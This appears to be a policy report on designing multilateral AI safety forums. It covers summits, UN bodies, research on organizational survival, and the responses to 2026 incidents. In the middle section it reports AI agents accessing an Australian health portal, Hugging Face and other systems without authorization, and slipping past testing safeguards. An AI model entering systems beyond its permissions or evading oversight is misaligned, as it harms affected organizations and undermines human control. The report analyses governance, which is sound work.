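# Can multilateral forums on AI safety stay relevant, and how should they be designed?

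## What AI safety forums are, and what losing relevance means

A multilateral forum is a body or recurring meeting in which three or more governments deal with a shared problem. Since 2023, governments have created or adapted many such forums for artificial intelligence. Some are summits that last a day or two, while others are standing bodies of the United Nations, treaty conferences, or networks of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. The forums address harms that cross borders, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons that choose their own targets, systems that their developers can no longer control, and human rights violations. Much of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only companies in the United States and China can currently build.

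A forum cannot order such a company to do anything. It works through governments, which may write its conclusions into law, follow them informally or disregard them. A forum can therefore keep meeting long after the people with influence over the technology have stopped paying attention to it.

### How a forum works

A forum needs a convener. The host government convenes a summit and picks the date, the guests and usually the draft text. At the UN, the General Assembly convenes a forum by passing a resolution. The resolution that created the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance scheduled its first two sessions alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and a development forum in New York in 2027. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reprints part of that resolution. A forum's founding text also sets its mandate, which is what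 it may do and on which subjects. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

Forums also differ in their decision rules. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects, so every member holds a veto. Some bodies vote by majority instead. A few use tacit acceptance, where a new rule binds members on a set date unless enough of them object. AI summits mostly avoid the need for a decision rule, because the host circulates a declaration and each government chooses whether to sign it.

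A secretariat is the permanent staff that does a forum's work between meetings. According to *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020), a typical small secretariat prepares meetings, translates, gives legal advice and handles outside communication. Larger ones also build up expertise and help to write and carry out policy. The UN Dialogue borrows its staff from four existing offices, an arrangement the United Nations (2026) calls a joint secretariat. The AI summits have no permanent staff, and each host largely starts afresh.

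Forums usually produce either a declaration or a treaty. A declaration contains voluntary commitments, which are public pledges with no legal penalty for breaking them. Governments can agree on one in a weekend. A treaty creates binding commitments. Negotiators settle the text, governments sign it, and each state must then ratify it, which means accepting it as law, often through a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those states. They still need domestic laws to apply its duties to companies.

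A framework convention shortens the wait by setting general duties first and leaving the details to later protocols or annexes. Verification, meaning checks that others can trust, strengthens either kind of text, but none of the AI bodies below has inspectors.

| Body (December 2026) | Members | Decision rule | Mandate | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (UK 2023, South Korea 2024, France 2025, India 2026, Switzerland 2027) | Governments, companies and experts the host invites | Each government signs the declaration or declines | Whatever the host puts on the agenda | None |
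| International network of AI safety institutes | Testing bodies of about ten governments, including the US and UK | Agreement among the institutes | Shared methods for testing advanced models | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | The experts settle their own text | A yearly scientific report | None; advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and civil society attending | No votes; two co-chairs write a summary | Non-military AI | None |
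| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | States in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons | Consensus | Elements of a possible agreement on such weapons | None unless states adopt and ratify a protocol |
| Council of Europe framework convention on AI | European and other states that choose to join | Each state ratifies for itself | AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
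| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven large democracies and the EU | Consensus | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | None |
| OECD work on AI | 38 mostly wealthy countries, plus others that adopt its principles | Mutual agreement | Principles and policy guidance | None |

Two other arrangements matter at least as much as some of these. The United States and China have agreed on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents, with a dedicated dialogue due in November 2026, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. It has only two parties, so it is not a multilateral forum. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organization. In *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, Alden and Chan (2025) interpret this organization as a possible counterpart to the G7.

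### Four tests of relevance

An outsider can judge a forum's relevance by checking four things against the public record, instead of relying on the host, who can call any meeting vital.

One test of relevance is whether the actors that matter take part. For AI safety, those are the United States, China, the companies that build frontier models, and governments that can regulate them. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the first UN Dialogue drew 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, but we can't tell from that number alone who had authority over a frontier model. Signatures are better evidence. When twenty countries and the EU called in 2026 for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, The Indian Express noted that the United States, China and India had not signed.

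A forum also has to make decisions before the facts change. The same column describes cybersecurity as a cautionary case. The UN first convened a group of government experts on the subject in 2004. Eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour followed in 2015, and the next round of talks deadlocked. Eleven years is slow, but a norm such as "do not attack critical infrastructure" was not out of date when it arrived, because it did not depend on the details of the technology. How long a forum can take therefore depends on what it is deciding.

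Outputs should also alter laws, tests or releases. Good evidence would be a statute that uses a forum's definition, an AI safety institute that adopts a shared test, or a company that holds back a model because it has reached a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a defined level of ability that triggers a duty such as testing or notice. The summary of the UN Dialogue's Geneva session is too general to have such effects. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four "areas of emerging convergence", among them that AI holds promise as well as risk and that gaps in computing power and skills persist. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports calls for investment and for the protection of children. Governments may need to agree on these points before they can agree on anything harder, but a regulator could not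 apply them to a model.

The last test is whether governments use the body in a crisis. Debre and Dijkstra note that the World Health Organization's secretariat became the key player in the SARS outbreak of 2002, and that the International Monetary Fund, which many people thought had outlived its usefulness, found a new role in the financial crisis of 2008. Before a crisis, the only evidence is indirect: named contacts, an agreed procedure, and some record of practice.

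These four tests can conflict. Inviting everyone helps with participation but tends to slow decisions, especially under a consensus rule. Some bodies don't need to pass all four. A scientific panel, for example, doesn't need to manage emergencies, but its findings should be used in laws or AI testing.

### The mismatch of speed

The timing test is where AI forums look weakest, and one comparison gives a sense of scale. The Dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United Nations has scheduled the next for May 2027, ten months later. Meanwhile Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in September 2026 that the top score on its capabilities index had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. So between the two sessions we should expect about

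14 points per year × 10/12 of a year ≈ 12 points.

The index behind the twelve-point figure combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale. It gives more weight to the tests that carry more information. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI explains in its guide to the index that it set one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150, and that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

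GPT-5 led the index with 150 when it came out in August 2025. Ten months later, in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. Delegates should expect a similar gap between one session of the Dialogue and the next. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in the same month that GPT-5 came out, so one such gap had already opened before the delegates first met.

The pace has also increased. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the top score rose by only 6 points a year, or 5 points in ten months. The 14-point rate is an average, and the top score moves in jumps. By mid-August 2026 no newer model had passed Claude Fable 5, which left the top score about 2 points below the trend line. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds new data and refits the index.

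When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. At that rate, twelve points would be a little over two doublings, or tasks about five times as long. However, this relation may not hold for the models of late 2026.

The index cannot show how dangerous a model is. A high-scoring model may have strong safeguards, and a narrow model that excels at one hazardous task may score low. Epoch AI warns that specialized systems can do badly on the index despite being very capable in their domain. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates the scores. An 8% higher score does not mean that a model is 8% more capable in any sense useful to ministers. The comparison supports only the claim that the models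 delegates discuss at one session will no longer be the leading ones at the next.

How much that matters depends on what the forums decide. A rule that lists particular models or relies on a fixed technical measure goes out of date about as fast as the most advanced models change. A rule tied to an ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, goes out of date more slowly, provided somebody keeps testing for that ability between meetings.

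### Dead, dormant and alive

A forum that falls behind does not usually close. Scholars of international relations long assumed that international organizations almost never close, but until fairly recently no one had counted how many do.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. These had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 ended within their first decade. Most ended by an explicit decision, with members dissolving 58, replacing 61 with a successor and merging 40 into other bodies. Another 48 fell into disuse, meaning they showed no sign of activity for more than ten years. Organizations with global membership survived better than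 regional ones, and those with broad functions survived better than those with a narrow purpose.

Counting only living and dead organizations misses those in between, which are the interesting ones for AI. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. A living organization meets at least once a year and makes some progress toward its stated goals. A dead one has a formal secretariat but never meets. A "zombie" keeps operating but achieves little. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

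Gray measured progress with a standard economic model that predicts how much two countries should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Gray counted an organization as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than the model predicted. This measure leaves out achievements in areas other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade, then turned to security and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. AI safety has no equivalent of trade figures, so anyone who wants to call an AI forum a zombie has to look at laws, tests and releases instead.

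Gray attributes the difference to staff, arguing that organizations stay alive when they can attract good people and let them act with some independence. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. As conditions in the city worsened, the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts.

Debre and Dijkstra reached a compatible result with a different method. They sampled 150 organizations from 1815 to 2014, of which 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had joined another body and 89 still existed. They then estimated how various features affected an organization's risk of dying in a given year. Having more than 50 staff made by far the clearest difference. In their full model for 1945–2014, organizations that large had about one-ninth the risk of smaller ones (coefficient −2.22; e^−2.22 ≈ 0.11). Over the whole period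 since 1815, they had closer to a quarter of the risk. Only four large organizations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations. Wars between members, economic downturns and shifts in power had no significant effect.

Clauses that let members withdraw or amend the treaty did not help organizations survive. Organizations that used majority voting were less likely to survive in their early years than those that decided by consensus, but after roughly a decade they became more likely to survive.

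There are two reasons to discount the staff finding a little. Governments pay for large secretariats in organizations they already value, so a large staff may reflect support rather than help an organization survive, and Debre and Dijkstra leave that question open. They also lacked exact staff numbers for a third of the sample, mostly organizations that had failed. They coded an organization as small when they found no sign of a sizable bureaucracy in the literature, which could exaggerate the link between staff size and survival.

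A bigger problem is that these samples would have excluded most AI forums. The summits have no secretariat. The UN panel and Dialogue are offshoots of an existing organization. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni leaves out such offshoots, but notes earlier work that found they died at a higher rate between 1981 and 1992. If the pattern carries over, AI forums have few of the features that protect an organization, but that is an extrapolation.

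### Survival is not relevance

All of this research is about whether organizations last or stay active, which is different from whether they stay relevant. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body founded in 1988, went eighteen years without a full meeting but still existed on paper throughout. An organization's work can also outlast it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade counts as a failure in Debre and Dijkstra's data because the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, yet its work continued in a stronger form. A large secretariat may even keep an irrelevant body going, since its staff have jobs to protect.

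An organization can decline without dying. *Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre, 2022) uses the dictionary definition of decline, a gradual and continuous loss of strength, numbers, quality or value. Decline can also reverse, even after the departure of a powerful member, which looks like the clearest failure of the participation test. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that when a region's dominant state leaves, the shock can prompt reform or bring countries back. The policy brief *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) makes the best case for patience with quiet bodies, arguing that continued meetings preserve legal authority, institutional memory and working contacts, which an organization can draw on when politics changes. The argument is sound, but it could be made for any stagnant body, so it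 needs some evidence that a given forum is preserving something a government would want to use.

### The main answers on offer

People who worry about irrelevance disagree about the remedy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want a UN-led forum open to every state. Others prefer a small club such as the G7, which Alden and Chan credit with more concrete results, though they note the usual complaints that clubs exclude most of the world and provoke rival blocs. A third group puts a deal between the United States and China first, arguing that rules without both frontier powers would leave much of the technology uncovered. Others think governments will accept real constraints only after a serious incident, so the useful work now is to prepare texts, contacts and procedures for that day. Some governments would rather rely on national rules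 than on international control. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, took this position at the UN Security Council in 2026 when he rejected centralized oversight of AI.

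## How international bodies responded to the AI incidents of 2026

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7 ended a summit in Évian, France, by promising to coordinate more closely on frontier AI. The next day an AI agent built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Several similar incidents became public over the summer. By mid-November a group of national leaders, the UN Security Council, the White House and the French president had all taken up the problem in some way. These five months provide the best evidence so far of how the forums perform after an AI incident.

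The G7 could hardly have prevented the breach, but its summit shows that governments were focused on AI's economic effects and on access to frontier models. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how these models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, because the US government had just barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the leaders over lunch for an "international forum" that would set accepted standards for testing.

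### What happened, and who knew when

The Australian case is the best documented. An OpenAI research team had set an AI agent to study public spending on medicines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent reached public and non-public files on a portal that holds statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The damage seems to have been small. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI's review found the agent had reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names, though investigators were still checking three other government sites. Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

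Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the breach and OpenAI's delay in reporting it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, and Australia's cyber security centre heard about it on 15 September.

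OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found the breach at some point in August, so it went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to report it. At least half of the delay was therefore a failure to notice the breach. The Australian government shares that failure, since its own systems did not flag the intrusion either.

In mid-July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and the break-in went undetected for about a week. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Reuters includes Google among the companies with such incidents, and reports that OpenAI chose in some cases not to disclose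 what its agents had done.

### How long each response took

| Date in 2026 | Actor | Step | Days after the breach | Days after OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI | Emails the Australian government | 84 | 0 |
| 15 September | Australian officials | Alert their cyber security centre | 89 | 5 |
| 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Publish the Call for Control | 95 | 11 |
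| 23 September | Australian prime minister | Tells the public | 97 | 13 |
| 23 September | UN Security Council | Meets on AI | 97 | 13 |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Sign a voluntary accord | 103 | 19 |
| 9 November | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Sign the Paris Call | 144 | 60 |

Counting from the Hugging Face break-in instead takes about four weeks off each figure for days after the breach.

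The table shows the order of events but does not establish cause. Much of the activity fell in late September because the General Assembly brings leaders to New York at that time every year, and France convened the Security Council session for that week. If OpenAI had sent its email in late October, it would have missed that week. None of these bodies has a procedure that an incident triggers. The first session of the UN's Dialogue on AI Governance opened less than three weeks after the breach, when nobody knew there was an incident to discuss.

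National governments acted faster when they had both information and authority. On 12 June, after US officials raised a possible security issue, Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with the order on foreign nationals. About two weeks after the email, Albanese disclosed the breach and announced an urgent review of how Australia handles AI-related cyber incidents. He said the lessons would inform a planned law on AI standards.

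### The Security Council session

The UN Security Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but on 23 September 2026 AI developers themselves asked it for controls. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to Seth Borenstein and Jennifer Peltz of the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

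Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, adopt common standards for testing models, build better means of evaluation and verification, and create an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. The reporting system is the request most relevant to the Australian case.

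Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, disagreed with the companies about how much they could do without governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company would slow down as much as necessary to make each system safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company. Bengio replied that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A company that would lose its position by slowing down alone needs a forum to set a common rule before it can act, but if it could slow down now, the lack of a forum is partly an excuse. The answer can depend on the precaution. A company can report a breach promptly whatever its rivals do, but it may need a common rule before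 it can delay a model by six months.

The United States opposed any new international authority. Kratsios, speaking for the White House, did not deny that AI carries risks. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In his view, governments should first build their own expertise and institutions, and international bodies should help by sharing good practice. He held that worries about control do not justify pausing AI development or constraining it with a new global structure, and that America's allies stand to share in the benefits. President Trump had put more emphasis on competition the day before. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he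 would not stifle the technology's growth, though his government would watch it closely through the Department of Justice.

The argument about expertise has some merit. A global regulator without skilled testers would have to rely on what companies told it, and better monitoring in Australia might have caught the intrusion in June. But a foreign company also knew about a breach and did not tell Australia for weeks. However skilled its officials become, Australia can't detect everything an American company's agents do abroad, and sharing good practice does not oblige the company to report it. A narrow duty to notify the affected country could close that gap, and it would be a much smaller step than creating a global regulator. Even the United States was open to something similar in its incident mechanism with China.

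China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said countries should be free to choose whose AI they use, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his company had made such a choice, using a Chinese model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions on what they would do.

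Reports of the session describe speeches but mention no resolution. As a permanent member of the Council, the United States can veto resolutions, so the Council could not have granted Amodei's requests over US objections. The meeting did bring together the two leading AI powers, several developers and the UN panel's co-chair, which few AI forums have done. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to pursue common standards at the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

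### The White House accord

Six days later Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, and prevent the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor would assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members would receive reports from everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

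The accord creates no new legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The clause on unintended access addresses the summer's incidents fairly directly, and good monitoring could have caught the Australian breach, which went unnoticed for weeks, sooner. However, none of the four layers involves notifying a government. The auditor and the monitoring teams report to the company's own board, so a company could follow the whole accord and still take a month to notify the Australian government.

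The accord's one clear strength as a domestic measure is that every American developer that Reuters connects with an incident signed it. International forums have had trouble getting the relevant companies to sign.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led the effort behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page statement with three requests, published on 21 September. It opens by referring to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorization.

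Leaders signed a request for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. But only a government can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to do so.

Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The last recommendation probably helps explain why Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed alongside the Nordic countries.

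Under the leaders' text, UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A body that meets when a model gains a dangerous ability would not have to wait for next year's session, which is the main source of delay in the forums described earlier. But the leaders committed only to exploring this. They did not name a threshold or a date, or say who would measure whether a model had crossed the threshold. The choice of evaluator decides whether the trigger would work, because an evaluator needs access to the model before release, and that access currently depends on the company and the government where the company is based.

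Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports give the number of countries as 22, but two of the signatories are Finnish and one is the Commission's president. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Albanese signed two days before he told the Australian public about the breach. The leaders of India, Japan and the two frontier AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign at launch. Neither did those of Britain and France, the European countries that had done most to host talks on AI safety. The statement remained open to other leaders.

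### The Paris Call

On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty people, many by video, to follow up the discussions at Évian. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain among the participants, along with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

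Governments, companies and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, which would draw on the international network of AI safety institutes. The evaluations would cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them.

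Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts test the models, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to shut the models down. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The Paris Call goes further than the White House accord because it covers reporting to others and liability, but its weak point is participation. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists all the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies, and four civil society groups. All of those governments except France had already signed the Call for Control, so the Paris Call added one government to that group, plus the companies, the largest of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.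 Britain and Japan took part without signing. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the American or Chinese government, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

The Paris Call is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he did not object to its contents but that they would not work without regulators to follow them up. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

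Governments could help enforce such principles by allowing only companies that follow them to sell advanced AI in their markets. None of the commitments that ABC Color describes does this, and it would be hard for these six countries to do alone. Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU, which makes many of the rules for their shared market, yet Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that no official EU representative took part. Dependence on foreign AI could also weaken their position. In June, the US government cut foreigners off from a model, and Macron asked for access. A threat to close the market is credible only if a country can do without the product for a while, or if enough countries make the threat together.

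### Does agreement need a crisis?

Three months before the Australian breach, the London think tank Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which predicted much of what followed. It argues that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, which in practice means after a crisis.

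Their reason is that the main players' interests conflict, and no redesign of summits will change that. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from binding itself abroad. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller powers care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Companies hold most of the information and far more money. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than the major labs spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous the models are.

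A crisis can temporarily weaken resistance to action. It concentrates harm and attention, shortens the time for decisions, and lets leaders or technical experts get past people who would normally block them. This opportunity ends when attention moves on. In this account, lasting change depends on how people frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main actors' incentives align for long enough.

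Wilkinson and colleagues base this on three cases. They count the response to the 2008 financial crash, which led to tougher international banking rules, as a success. They count the response to COVID-19 as a failure, since governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 falls in between. This malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide. Britain reorganized its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a prepared procedure.

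They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, it falls in a field with respected technical experts, and bodies for coordination already exist.

The incidents of 2026 met few of those criteria. The breaches were real and the companies admitted them, but the known harm was slight, with no reported deaths or large losses. The major powers were not equally hurt either, since American companies' agents were responsible and the one government known to be affected was Australia's. Cybersecurity does have respected experts, and Australia had a national centre ready to act once the message arrived, but nobody had the job of receiving it internationally. An $8 billion attack on a hundred countries had been too small to bring new international rules, so the loss of some health statistics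 was not going to bring them either.

The response to the incidents fits the WannaCry pattern quite well. Australia began a review, and the White House obtained promises from US companies. The international response consisted of voluntary statements, with no binding rule. When Kratsios spoke, the US government had known about the Hugging Face break-in for two months but had not changed its position on the most important question.

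That is weak support for the thesis, though, because someone who thinks that the United States and China will refuse international constraints even after a disaster would also have expected five months of voluntary statements. To tell the two views apart, we would need a shock that hurts both countries, and on the whole this one was too mild. The incidents don't refute the thesis either. Governments and companies clearly can start talking without a crisis, since Altman asked for an international forum the day before the Australian breach and the G7 was already discussing frontier AI. But the thesis is about binding commitments, which nobody made.

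The thesis also has a problem that more incidents won't fix. Three crises can show that agreement sometimes follows a disaster, but showing that it needs one would take a comparison with agreements that governments reached in calmer times. The paper itself mentions one, the 2016 Kigali Amendment on phasing down a group of refrigerant gases. Negotiators had a draft ready for years, and governments adopted it once their positions had aligned. If any failure can be attributed to missing conditions, it is also hard to say what would count against the theory. Waiting for a crisis assumes it will be bad enough to change minds and mild enough to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and do not recommend waiting.

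They advise preparing, and most of their advice would be sensible even if the thesis were wrong. Governments should draft treaty texts in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks and modules that can be matched to the event. AI safety institutes should have formal emergency powers and rapid-response teams that work across borders. Developers should build in ways to halt their systems. Officials should have back-channels to their counterparts and to the companies, and should rehearse together, including how they would establish and announce who was responsible.

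By November the signatories of the Paris Call had promised some of these measures, mainly shutdown mechanisms and early warnings. The Australian case gives a rough idea of how much time each measure could save. A named contact in the Australian government would have saved at most the five days that OpenAI's email took to reach the cyber security centre. A duty to report within a few days of discovery would have saved most of the 10 to 40 days that OpenAI took to write after discovering the breach. Noticing the breach when it happened would have saved the most time, up to 74 days, but only OpenAI or the Australian agency that ran the portal could have done that.

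## The AI summits and the safety institutes they created

The Paris Call relies on the international network of AI safety institutes for its testing. That network grew out of a series of AI summits that Britain started in 2023. The summits originally focused on the safety of frontier models, but by 2026 their final text did not contain the word "safety".

### Four summits, four agendas

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable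 models and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop national policies based on those risks, and to meet again in 2024. At the summit, the United States also announced its own AI safety institute, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

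South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither, though according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, it did not rule out taking part in future.

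The ministers' statement is the most specific safety text governments have produced at the summits. As reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), it names AI abilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight, or replicating without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit.

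That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. France, with India as co-chair, gave most of the agenda to AI in the public interest, energy use, jobs and the digital divide. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has one short paragraph on trust and safety, which praises the two earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises more work on transparency and on the integrity of information. It does not mention the thresholds.

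Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the text in Paris, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not, and their objections differed. Reuters reported that the Americans gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister said the country would sign only what was in its national interest, and the British government complained that the text was vague on global governance and contained too little on national security.

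India organized the New Delhi summit of February 2026 around seven pillars, including secure and trusted AI. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The endorsers mostly "take note" of projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a platform for sharing successful uses of it. The security pillar offers a similar collection of tools and benchmarks, and recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

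Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority returns at least the word "safe" to the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

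### How the subject drifted

Each government has its own reasons for hosting a summit. The series has no charter, permanent staff or fixed mandate, so hosts are not obliged to finish what their predecessors began. Ministers in Seoul planned proposals on thresholds, but nobody was responsible for continuing that work at the Paris summit, so France could choose whether to take it up.

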